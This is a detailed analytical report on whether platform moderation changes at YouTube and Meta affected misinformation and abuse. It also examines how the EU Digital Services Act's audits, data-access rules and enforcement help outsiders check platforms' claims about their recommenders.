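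Pisharody, Norton and colleagues (2025), in *Changes in YouTube's Content Moderation Policy Had Little Detectable Impact*, tested whether the flood came. They read 425 articles and posts from sources that had spread election denial, and picked out phrases that people used only for that purpose. "Falsified voter registration" went on the list, for example, but "voter registration" did not. They then used the list to search YouTube, to pick out posts from a sample of 1,000 Facebook pages and groups, and to measure how often people searched for the phrases on YouTube and Google. They also followed 90 far-right and conspiracy groups on Telegram, a messaging app. These are their main estimates:

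| Outcome | Estimated change | p-value or 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube videos found per day | −46 | p = 0.21 |
| YouTube channels posting them per day | −18 | p = 0.50 |
| Election denial posts per day, Facebook sample | +0.8 | p = 0.79 |
| Posts per day, Telegram groups | −155 | p = 0.47 |
| People posting per day, Telegram groups | −8 | p = 0.46 |
| Average views per post, Telegram groups | −2,400 | p = 0.16 |
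| Searches on YouTube | +25% | −17% to +155% |
| Searches on Google | −8.7% | −24% to +13% |

Only one of the 11 outcomes tested changed significantly. Telegram groups discussed election conspiracies slightly less after 2 June, but the decline had begun before the policy changed.

### Measuring a jump on one day

For the daily counts, the researchers used regression discontinuity. This method usually compares people just above and just below a cutoff, such as students who narrowly passed or failed an exam. Here the cutoff is a date. The researchers fitted one curve to the days before 2 June and another to the days from 2 June onwards, and measured the gap between the two curves at the cutoff:

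effect = value the later curve gives for 2 June − value the earlier curve gives for 2 June

Days close to the cutoff count most. The weight of each day is

weight = 1 − days from the cutoff ÷ bandwidth

and days outside the bandwidth count for nothing. With a bandwidth of 20 days, a day five days from the cutoff has a weight of 0.75, and one 15 days away has a weight of 0.25.

Using only nearby days makes it less likely that some other event explains a difference, but the method detects only a sudden jump. Suppose people upload 100 election denial videos a day until 2 June, and the number then grows by three each day. It reaches 187 by 1 July, yet the gap on 2 June is zero. Creators who had to open new channels and rebuild an audience would probably have produced this kind of gradual growth. Because 2 June 2023 was a Friday, the next two days, which have almost full weight, fell on a weekend.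 If people post fewer political videos at weekends, this could lower the estimate.

The researchers used a different method for searches because the data were weekly. They built a synthetic comparison series, a weighted mix of other search terms that the policy should not have affected. Software chose the mix that best matched searches for election denial before June, then used it to predict what those searches would have been afterwards without the policy change. Searches on YouTube actually averaged 7.4 on Google's index of search interest, compared with a prediction of 6.6, which implies a rise of 12%. The reported 25% is probably the average percentage change across the model's many simulated predictions, and a few very low predictions can raise that average considerably.

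### "Not detected" and "no effect"

The interval for YouTube searches runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 155%, so the result is compatible with either a slight drop or more than a doubling. The Google result is more informative because it makes a rise of more than 13% unlikely. Any change could also be partly due to Donald Trump's indictment in Georgia on 15 August, which was followed by a spike in searches.

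The p-value for the number of videos implies a similarly wide range, from about 118 fewer a day to 26 more. YouTube had removed "tens of thousands" of videos under the rule in about 900 days. If the total was 20,000, ending the removals could have added an average of 22 videos a day, an increase the study might well have missed. A total of 50,000 would mean 55 a day, which is outside the range, but YouTube probably removed most of them soon after the 2020 election and relatively few by 2023.

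The count is also an imprecise measure of election denial, because the searches found news reports and debunking videos that used the same phrases. If 20 of 200 matching videos a day supported the claims, doubling those 20 would raise the total by only 10%. Pisharody and colleagues reply that discussion of election denial would also have grown if election denial had, which is reasonable for a large increase but less so for a modest one. They stopped at the fifth page of results, so once a search had filled five pages, new uploads could not raise its count. YouTube's search also drops many older videos, which makes daily counts less reliable.

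Most of the data end a month after the change, and the search data end about three months after it. The next presidential election was 17 months away. The researchers chose a short period because over a longer one they could not have separated the effects of the policy change from those of the campaign, the indictments and everything else that affected interest in election fraud.

The study's YouTube outcomes measure supply (videos and channels) and demand (searches), not recommendations. YouTube withdrew only a rule about removal, and said it would still show authoritative sources prominently in search and recommendations. A video that YouTube would have deleted in May could therefore stay online in July but rarely be recommended. The result is good evidence against a sudden surge in election denial, but it doesn't show whether demotion works.

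### Why banned creators might stay away

Pisharody and colleagues suggest that many creators had little reason to return. YouTube had banned some of them more than two years earlier, and they had built audiences on other platforms. It did not restore their old accounts or videos, so they would have had to start again. They also risked another ban, because YouTube still prohibited some false claims about voting and future elections. Demand may have been low too, since 2023 was between elections.

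This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not follow individual creators to test it. At least some creators wanted to return to YouTube. Media Matters' *Right-wing media celebrate YouTube's new policy allowing election misinformation* quotes Brian Lupo, a commentator whom YouTube had reportedly banned in 2021, as writing "YouTube back in play!!!!" Badlands Media, a QAnon account, asked its followers to subscribe on YouTube and promised to test the new policy.

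### YouTube's changes in 2024 and 2025

YouTube loosened its rules again in December 2024, this time without an announcement. According to Engadget's *YouTube now allows more harmful misinformation on its platform*, it told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of their content broke the rules, up from a quarter. In its training material, YouTube included a video falsely claiming that COVID-19 vaccines can change people's genes, and told moderators that the public interest outweighed the risk of harm.

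YouTube's spokesperson, Nicole Bell, said that such exceptions applied to a small fraction of videos and kept the company from removing, for example, an hours-long podcast over one short clip. This is a fair argument for long videos, but the gene claim was the subject of the video. YouTube had also reportedly removed 22% more videos for hate and abuse than a year earlier. Uploaders may have posted more such videos, so it is impossible to tell from that figure whether YouTube's rules had become looser or stricter.

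The press reported the new guidance about six months after it took effect, so nobody outside YouTube could have planned a test. The date of an official change can also be unclear. Cheddar's *YouTube to start bringing back creators banned for misinformation* says YouTube's separate COVID-19 rules ended in 2024, but Bell said in June 2025 that YouTube had retired the last of them "earlier this year".

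On 23 September 2025 YouTube's parent company, Alphabet, told a Republican lawmaker that YouTube would allow creators banned under its expired COVID-19 and election rules to return. Malay Mail's *YouTube lets banned creators back, ending Covid and US election blocks* (2025) described this as a victory for allies of President Trump, who had long accused platforms of using misinformation policies to censor conservatives. But Blaze Media's *YouTube offers 'second chances' to banned creators* reported that when two far-right commentators, Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes, immediately opened new channels, YouTube promptly removed the channels.

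In October YouTube began a pilot programme that lets some banned creators request a new channel at least a year after losing the old one. They do not get their subscribers back, but they can upload their old videos again if the videos meet current rules. YouTube considers how severe the violations were and whether the creator might still cause harm. In August 2026 YouTube still called the programme a gradual pilot and did not offer it to everyone who was eligible.

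Because creators returned gradually, a simple before-and-after comparison is unsuitable. Researchers could instead follow each creator from the day their new channel opened, as with Facebook's penalties for groups. This would cover only creators whom YouTube had judged safe enough to readmit, so the results might not apply to those it had turned down.

### Meta's changes in January 2025

Meta announced its own reversal in January 2025 under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with Community Notes, switched off much of its automated detection of harmful posts, and stopped limiting how much political content it showed people.

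Some civil liberties advocates partly agreed with Meta's reasons. EFF (2025), a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes, some of which reportedly censored LGBTQ+ content. EFF hoped Meta would relax its restrictions evenly and not just for popular political topics. Other groups argued that the changes encouraged abuse and drove its targets to censor themselves. UltraViolet's *New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025) supports this with a survey of 7,000 users, mainly women and LGBTQ people. The survey covers what these users experienced or believed, so it cannot establish what Meta hosted or recommended.

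Meta's changes are hard to evaluate because it made them at the same time, and any of the three could increase misinformation. Without fact-checkers, Meta demotes fewer posts for being false. Less automated detection leaves more harmful posts online. When Meta shows people more politics, they see more political posts of every kind, including false ones.

### What researchers have measured since

None of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 separates a change in how often a platform recommends misinformation from a change in how much of it the platform hosts. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, but it covers news in general. It compares the number of reactions, such as likes, to posts from 40 American news organisations with the number to posts from 21 pages about sport, shops, restaurants and entertainment.

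Reactions to news posts fell by about 78% while Facebook was giving news less prominence, although news organisations kept posting. Reactions then began to rise around 9 December 2024, according to software that detects breaks in a data series. The average news post received 633 reactions before that date and 1,193 afterwards, an increase of 88%. The increase occurred only among outlets that independent ratings classed as low or medium quality.

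Because the supply of news was stable, a change in visibility is a reasonable explanation. But the estimated break came four weeks before Meta's announcement on 7 January, and the data end on 13 February, so almost half of the "after" period preceded the announcement. That period also included Trump's return to office, and Talaga and colleagues say they cannot tell whether such events caused the increase. They report that two earlier falls were significantly larger for news than for the other pages, but no such difference for this rise. Reactions are also only a proxy for what people see, and a low-quality outlet can publish accurate stories.

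In studies of abuse on Facebook, a change in the volume of comments can easily be mistaken for a change in moderation. ADL's *Nearly Five-Fold Increase in Antisemitic Harassment on Facebook* (2025) examined comments on the pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress. Antisemitic comments rose from 6.5 a day to almost 30 after 4 February 2025, but the total number of comments rose eightfold. If both figures cover the same periods, the antisemitic share fell by about 40%, though ADL, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, describes it as relatively constant.

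ADL concluded that Meta was moderating less of everything. Weaker moderation alone probably doesn't explain the eightfold rise, because Meta would previously have had to delete seven of every eight comments. It is more plausible that interest in Congress surged or that Meta showed posts by members of Congress to more people.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, compared the six months before Meta's change with the six months after, using comments addressed to 100 members of the House of Representatives. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* gives the counts. The total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the rates in the last two columns are a fairer comparison:

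| Type of comment | Number before | Number after | Per 10,000 before | Per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |

The rate of bullying did not change, so the whole increase in bullying came from the growth in comments. Threats and hate rose by about 70% as a share of all comments. Less moderation could explain this, especially since Meta's automated removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million over the same periods. But Meta was also recommending more political posts, which may have brought in angrier commenters. The language models that labelled the comments were about 79% accurate, and nobody counted false claims.

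Meta replied that hate speech had remained stable throughout 2025 by its own measure, prevalence, which estimates how much of what people view breaks its rules. Both findings could be true, since comments to politicians are a tiny part of Facebook. Prevalence is also a poor guide to the effect of a rule change, because posts that the new rules allow no longer count as violations. Meta has also changed how it measures. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), it attributed several increases largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label its samples. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), it announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports.

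A better study of visibility would compare posts that people share equally often. *How Facebook's Algorithmic Tweaks Affected Engagement with News URLs over Time* (Snurb, 2026) describes research that Fabio Giglietto presented at a conference in June 2026, which asked why Facebook links with the same number of shares reach audiences of vastly different sizes. If false and accurate links with equal numbers of shares reached similar audiences before January 2025 but the false ones reached larger audiences afterwards, increased sharing could not explain the difference. Researchers would also have to match the accounts that shared the links, because one share by a page with two million followers can reach far more people than a share by a page with 2,000.

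## What outsiders cannot check, and what legal access to data adds

Nobody outside YouTube has been able to confirm its claim that US watch time from recommendations of borderline content fell by 70% during 2019. WIRED reports that Mark Sargent, who makes flat-earth videos, saw his views drop steeply after YouTube began changing its recommendations, and that viewers complained that conspiracy videos had become hard to find. These are signs of a change, but neither they nor an external audit can show how much watch time changed.

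Suppose a platform makes 100,000 recommendations a day, and the share that goes to borderline videos falls from 5% to 3%. Viewing could have changed in any of these invented ways:

| | Before | After, case A | After, case B | After, case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation share | 5% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Clicks on borderline recommendations | 500 | 150 | 300 | 360 |
| Minutes watched per click | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
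| Total watch time in minutes | 5,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 5,400 |
| Number of viewers | 400 | 140 | 300 | 120 |

In cases A and B watch time falls by 70%, but the number of viewers falls by 65% in A and only 25% in B. In case C the number of viewers falls by 70% while watch time rises by 8%. Case C could happen if the platform stopped recommending the videos to people who rarely clicked on them and kept recommending them to enthusiasts. In all three cases an audit would record 5% and then 3%, which would be consistent with a claimed 70% fall in watch time even though that claim is false in case C.

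Browser extensions come closer, but Chen and colleagues' panel started in July 2020, too late for this comparison. Researchers using any such panel would also have to guess which videos YouTube counted as borderline.

### Records that would settle the question

Four kinds of internal records would answer most of what outsiders cannot:

- **The treated set, with dates.** This is a list of the videos and channels that YouTube demoted, and when each demotion began and ended. Researchers could relabel a sample, check whether the category had changed between January and December, and measure each video from its own start date.
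- **Impressions by surface.** An impression is one showing of a video to one user. Researchers would need the counts for the home page, the watch-next list and search, separated by country and by whether the user subscribed to the channel.
- **The candidate pool.** These are the videos the recommender could have chosen, including any that YouTube excluded before ranking. With the impressions, they would give the harmful share of the pool and relative promotion directly.
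- **A holdback group.** This is a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old recommender while everyone else gets the new one.

The holdback group, whose members stay on the old recommender, is the most valuable for establishing cause. Suppose the average user watches ten minutes of borderline videos a month from recommendations in January. By October the figure is three minutes for most users and six for the holdback group. The company can truthfully report a fall of 70%. But viewing would have fallen to six minutes anyway, because of removals, a loss of interest or a change in the news, so the new recommender cut it by half rather than by 70%.

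A comparison with a holdback group, for whom demotion was never switched on, can also miss part of the effect of demotion. If demotion discourages creators from making misinformation videos, the holdback group will find fewer of them too. The recommender may also learn from both groups, so the behavior of one may affect what the other is shown. If YouTube kept no holdback group in 2019, nobody can create one retroactively. The company could run a new experiment by switching demotion off for some users, but that would mean deliberately recommending more misinformation to them.

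Researchers would also need a way to check the company's records. They could ask volunteers to record their screens, then look for the same impressions in the company's logs.

### Reasons for withholding them

Companies can give three main reasons for keeping such records private, and each applies to some of the records more than others.

Individual viewing histories can reveal a person's health or politics, so privacy is a serious reason to withhold them. It is a weaker reason to withhold total impressions per video or average watch time in two large groups, since these figures need not identify any viewer. A list of the videos YouTube demoted does identify their uploaders. YouTube may have demoted some videos by mistake, and publishing the list could damage the uploaders' reputations, but researchers could use it confidentially.

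The second reason is that uploaders could get around the rules. With a long enough list of demoted videos, someone could train a copy of YouTube's classifier and test new videos against it before uploading them. This is a good argument against publishing a current list, but a weaker one against publishing a list of videos demoted in 2019, particularly if YouTube has retrained its classifier since.

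Commercial secrecy matters most for the candidate pool, because disclosing it could show competitors how the recommender works. It hardly applies to watch time, since YouTube publicised a percentage calculated from it. Buntain and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder research and strengthen suspicions of censorship.

Together these are good reasons to control access to the data, but not to refuse it entirely. The European Union has tried to write that compromise into law.

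### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, regulates online platforms in the EU. Its strictest rules cover services with at least 45 million monthly users there, about 10% of the population, including YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. These are the articles that matter most for recommendations:

| Article | What the platform must do |
|---|---|
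| 27 | Explain the main parameters of its recommender and any options for changing them |
| 34 | Assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year |
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |
| 40 | Give regulators and researchers access to data |

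Systemic risks include negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes" and on public health, according to the definition quoted in *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). The assessment must cover risks from algorithms. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Misinformation can clearly contribute to such risks, but the DSA doesn't limit its share of recommendations or require companies to prove the figures they publish. YouTube's 70% figure also falls outside the DSA because it describes American users in 2019, while the law concerns risks in the EU and came later.

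Another provision, Article 17, requires a platform that demotes a post because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms to tell the uploader and give reasons. These notices could help identify the treated set, but they are least likely to cover the videos in the 2019 pledge. Borderline content does not quite break YouTube's rules, so the company could argue that demoting it requires no notice.

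### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

The Code of Conduct on Disinformation is the closest thing in this system to a promise about recommendations. It began as a voluntary code, and platforms that sign it commit to measures such as promoting trustworthy sources and amplifying misleading content less. The European Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it on 13 February 2025 as a code of conduct under the DSA. Since 1 July 2025, independent auditors have had to check each year whether signatories keep their commitments, and the Code has been a benchmark for whether a platform is doing enough about risks under Article 35.

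Signatories can still choose which measures to accept. TikTok, for example, did not sign up to a measure that would let outside auditors check the accuracy of a platform's own reporting on disinformation and advertising income. The same measure would have accreditation services assess how well the platform enforces its policies.

Large platforms that sign the Code report on their actions every six months, but they often leave out the totals needed to interpret their figures. In its report for the second half of 2025, TikTok stated that it had proactively removed more than 98% of videos that broke its integrity and authenticity policies. But a company can count only the violations it has found. If 10,000 videos broke the rules and TikTok found and removed 1,000, including 980 before anyone reported them, it could report a proactive removal rate of 98% while the other 9,000 stayed online.

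### What the audits tested

Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first DSA audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which cover August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY audited the first three and KPMG audited TikTok. On recommenders, Solarova and colleagues looked at how the auditors checked the options that users have:

| Platform | What the auditors reported |
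|---|---|
| YouTube | They inspected recommendations before and after changing the options, and concluded that the options influenced the main parameters |
| Facebook and Instagram | They inspected the service and found that users could easily select and change their preferred recommender |
| TikTok | They could not get enough evidence to tell whether the options had worked properly throughout the period |

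These tests check whether a setting exists and has any effect. None of them measures how often a platform recommends misinformation. The YouTube report does not give the size of the options' effect, and the Facebook and Instagram reports are almost identical although the two services are quite different. The TikTok auditors were the most open about what they could not establish, and TikTok received the worse result.

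Solarova and colleagues studied only rules on recommender options, minors and advertising, and saw only the public versions of the reports, so the audits may include more thorough tests that they did not see. But they describe a general weakness in the method. The auditors follow a standard that grew out of financial auditing and uses interviews, documents and inspections at particular moments. These methods suit a payroll system better than a recommender that keeps learning. Information from the platform can also be wrong. An earlier study found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented.

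Even whether users can find the options is disputed. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi (2026) filed a complaint alleging that YouTube makes its option for recommendations without profiling counter-intuitive and hard to access.

The next audits covered recommenders and risk to some extent. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) lists auditors' recommendations on how Google explains its recommenders and assesses systemic risks. Across the industry, however, the most common failures were procedural. KPMG compared the 2024/2025 audit reports and found that auditors most often gave a negative opinion, in 43% of the reports, on a rule about promptly notifying people of decisions on content they had reported.

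Auditors can be tougher, but each platform chooses and pays its own auditor. X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced systemic risks, even though the Commission was still investigating the same subjects. X then changed auditors while the other companies kept theirs, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Other auditors could conclude that X was punishing FTI, though the change does not prove it.

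The audits do not cover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation until their third cycle, for 2025 to 2026, according to the auditing magazine Compact. They covered a similar code on hate speech earlier. Of the seven large platforms that had signed that code, five included it in their 2025 audit reports, TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments.

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the reports available on 1 December, when some were still unpublished. Child safety was their main topic. Scott and Jahangir note that the reports measure companies against the risks listed in the DSA and do not establish whether users are safe. For instance, TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but it was unclear whether these were all the synthetic videos on the platform.

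### How requests for data have fared

Under Article 40(12), researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Under Article 40(4), researchers who have passed a vetting process can ask for internal data. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) points out that applicants can be anywhere in the world if they belong to a non-profit institution and study systemic risks in the EU.

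Platforms screen applicants even for the public route, which ought to be easy. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes unexplained rejections, delays of weeks or months, and data that differ from what ordinary users see. The fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language in December 2024, and again in October 2025. Its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports that only LinkedIn supplied the sample. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their data interfaces, and the researchers had to collect posts from Facebook, Instagram and X through search and third-party tools. No platform provided the non-public data on advertising income.

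A random sample would have been especially useful because it would have shown what YouTube hosts without the gaps in its search interface. LinkedIn's cooperation suggests that providing one is technically possible, though LinkedIn has much less misinformation to expose.

The route to internal data opened later. The Commission adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and its request portal was live by that autumn, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) recounts. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) sets out the procedure:

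1. The researchers apply, and explain how the data would help them understand a systemic risk in the EU or judge whether a platform has reduced it enough.
2. The regulator in the country where the platform is established, which is Ireland for YouTube, Meta and TikTok, decides how the platform should provide the data and sends it a reasoned request.
3. The platform accepts or asks for changes. Article 40(5) allows it to object that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.
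4. If they disagree, the two sides can try mediation before access begins.

In principle, researchers could use this to request all four kinds of records for European users, but several things could stop them in practice. Annabell (2026) argues in *Regulating a floating signifier* that the DSA never defines "data", and that companies interpret the word narrowly as aggregated, anonymised and predefined datasets. Such a company might hand over weekly totals of borderline watch time but not the list of demoted videos. Without that list, researchers could not check what the totals include.

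Speed is another problem. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) expected the first requests to be slow because researchers, regulators, data protection officers and platforms would have different expectations. European privacy law adds work by requiring researchers to justify processing personal data. By September 2026 the benefits were still somewhat unclear. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, summarises a keynote by the social scientist Katrin Weller that presented Article 40 as helpful but imperfect.

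The public can sometimes obtain risk assessments before a platform publishes them. The European Ombudsman, which handles complaints about EU institutions, was not convinced that the Commission could presume these reports were confidential until the audit was finished. But a risk assessment is the company's own account, so getting it early only helps people check what the company has said.

### Enforcement

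The Commission can demand internal documents that researchers cannot get, so an investigation could in principle test a claim such as YouTube's. So far, the Commission has concentrated on other subjects. KPMG counted 58 formal requests for information up to the time of its comparison of the 2024/2025 audits. These had led to 15 investigations, of which only three had concluded, two with binding commitments and one with a fine.

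The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for failing to give researchers proper access to public data. Its case against TikTok also covers researchers' access and the design of TikTok's algorithms, according to European Interest's *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on transparency in advertising*.

The most relevant case for recommendations is the Commission's preliminary finding, announced on 6 November 2026, that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. Officials told journalists that this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission considered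 its analysis and safeguards inadequate. TikTok can still contest the finding.

The case shows that a regulator is willing to examine what a recommender does with a particular kind of content, which the first audits of user settings did not attempt. However, neither this case nor the latest one against Meta is about misinformation. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (3 December 2026) concerns scam advertisements. The Commission's evidence suggests that this risk remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, so yearly reporting evidently did not fix the problem.

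### Science Feedback's measurements of prevalence

Without the samples it had asked for, Science Feedback and its partners built their own. They measured prevalence in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, first in spring 2025 and again in October 2025. For the second measurement they searched six platforms for about 100 terms per language on health, climate change, migration, the war in Ukraine and national politics, and collected 3.3 million posts. A language model removed irrelevant posts. The researchers then drew 500 posts per platform and country at random, giving a post with a million views 100 times the chance of one with 10,000, and professional fact-checkers labelled them. Prevalence is

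misinformation ÷ (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

Unverifiable posts are mostly opinions. The first column below comes from Science Feedback's *What our first measurement says about disinformation on major platforms in Europe*, and the other two from the second measurement:

| Platform | Spring 2025 | October 2025 | 95% interval, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | about 20% | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% |
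| Facebook | about 13% | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% |
| YouTube | about 8% | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% |
| X | about 11% | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% |
| Instagram | about 8% | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% |
| LinkedIn | about 2% | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% |

These figures are probably the best available comparison between platforms. TikTok's 25% misinformation rate applies only to widely viewed posts on five contentious subjects, after the researchers had excluded entertainment and other irrelevant material. Half of the search terms were either ambiguous, such as "vaccine side effects", or typical of false claims, such as "climate scam", which probably raises the measured rates. The intervals account for sample size and disagreement between fact-checkers, but not for the choice of search terms, which the researchers have examined in a separate study.

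Prevalence approximates exposure when posts are weighted by views. The weighting also corrects for a platform's search ranking misleading posts low, as long as the search returns them at all. But views come from subscriptions, searches and outside links as well as from recommendations, so prevalence combines the effects of supply, demand and promotion.

The rise on YouTube, for example, is too large to be sampling error if the first measurement was about as precise as the second, but any of the three could have caused it. Fact-checkers judged that 19% of the misinformation on YouTube in October was AI-generated, so new uploads may have contributed.

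Science Feedback considers the similar results of its two measurements a sign that the method is sound and the problem is structural. The similarity makes a fluke unlikely, but both measurements used much the same approach, so any bias in the search terms would have affected both.

The researchers also tried to measure amplification by counting interactions per post for every 1,000 followers. Accounts that repeatedly posted misinformation received about 11 times as many as credible accounts on YouTube and about ten times as many on X, a gap the researchers call the "misinformation premium". This is weaker evidence about recommenders than it appears, because credible accounts had much larger audiences on average, and large accounts may get fewer interactions per follower whatever they post. For example, an account with 2,000 followers and 100 interactions per post scores 50, while one with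 two million followers and 10,000 interactions per post scores 5. That would be a premium of ten even if the recommender treated both alike. Comparing accounts of similar size would be a better test.

### Reporting climate videos to YouTube and TikTok

A more direct way to test a rule is to report videos that break it and see how the platform responds. Science Feedback did this with Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking foundation, and published the results on 13 October 2026 as *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*. An AI model searched for French and Spanish videos that probably broke the platforms' climate rules, and fact-checkers confirmed the most viewed ones. The two organisations reported these videos and others from known repeat offenders, for a total of 174 to TikTok and 163 to YouTube.

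The platforms have different rules, and YouTube's do not forbid climate misinformation. Since 2021, however, YouTube has not allowed advertising on videos that contradict the scientific consensus, so the testers reported only videos that were earning money. YouTube answered none of the reports, and 72 hours later fewer than 5% of the videos (eight at most) showed signs of having lost their income.

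TikTok prohibits misinformation that denies climate change or misrepresents its causes. It restricted a small minority of the reported videos, mostly by demoting them under its rule on conspiracy theories, and left up others that made nearly identical claims. The testers appealed 147 times, and TikTok changed none of its decisions.

This is strong evidence that reporting such a video rarely leads to action. It is less clear how well the platforms enforce their rules overall, because the testers could find only videos that were still online, and on YouTube they chose only those still earning money. The sample therefore leaves out videos the platforms had already dealt with. If TikTok removes nine in ten such videos within a day of upload, a test like this would examine only the remaining tenth. The testers also waited only three days, and outside tools can miss changes in a video's advertising.

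The test reveals even less about recommendations. A video can earn money from subscribers and searches even if YouTube hardly recommends it. In 2020, YouTube's spokesman listed climate misinformation among the content the company recommended less, so YouTube may have demoted all 163 videos or none of them long before anyone reported them. On TikTok, the testers learned that some videos had been demoted, but not how much their reach fell.

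A modified test could measure the effect of reporting videos to a platform. Testers could confirm that 300 videos fall under the platform's promise, report a randomly chosen half, and compare the views of the two halves over several weeks. Any difference would be an effect of reporting, because the halves would be similar in age, subject and public interest. The test still would not show how much the platform had demoted the videos beforehand. To measure that, researchers would need to know which videos the platform had demoted.

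### The contrast with the United States

The United States has no general federal law like Article 40, although the best-known promises, including YouTube's, began there. American researchers depend largely on the access companies offer, which has shrunk. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024.

Courts can impose duties on a single company. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, gives the example of Meta, which recently agreed to default time limits and other protections for American teenagers in a multi-billion-dollar settlement that still needed a court's approval. Boutopoulou asks who will be able to check independently whether these measures work. In the United States, whether outsiders can check any promise about recommendations also still depends mostly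 on the company that made it.
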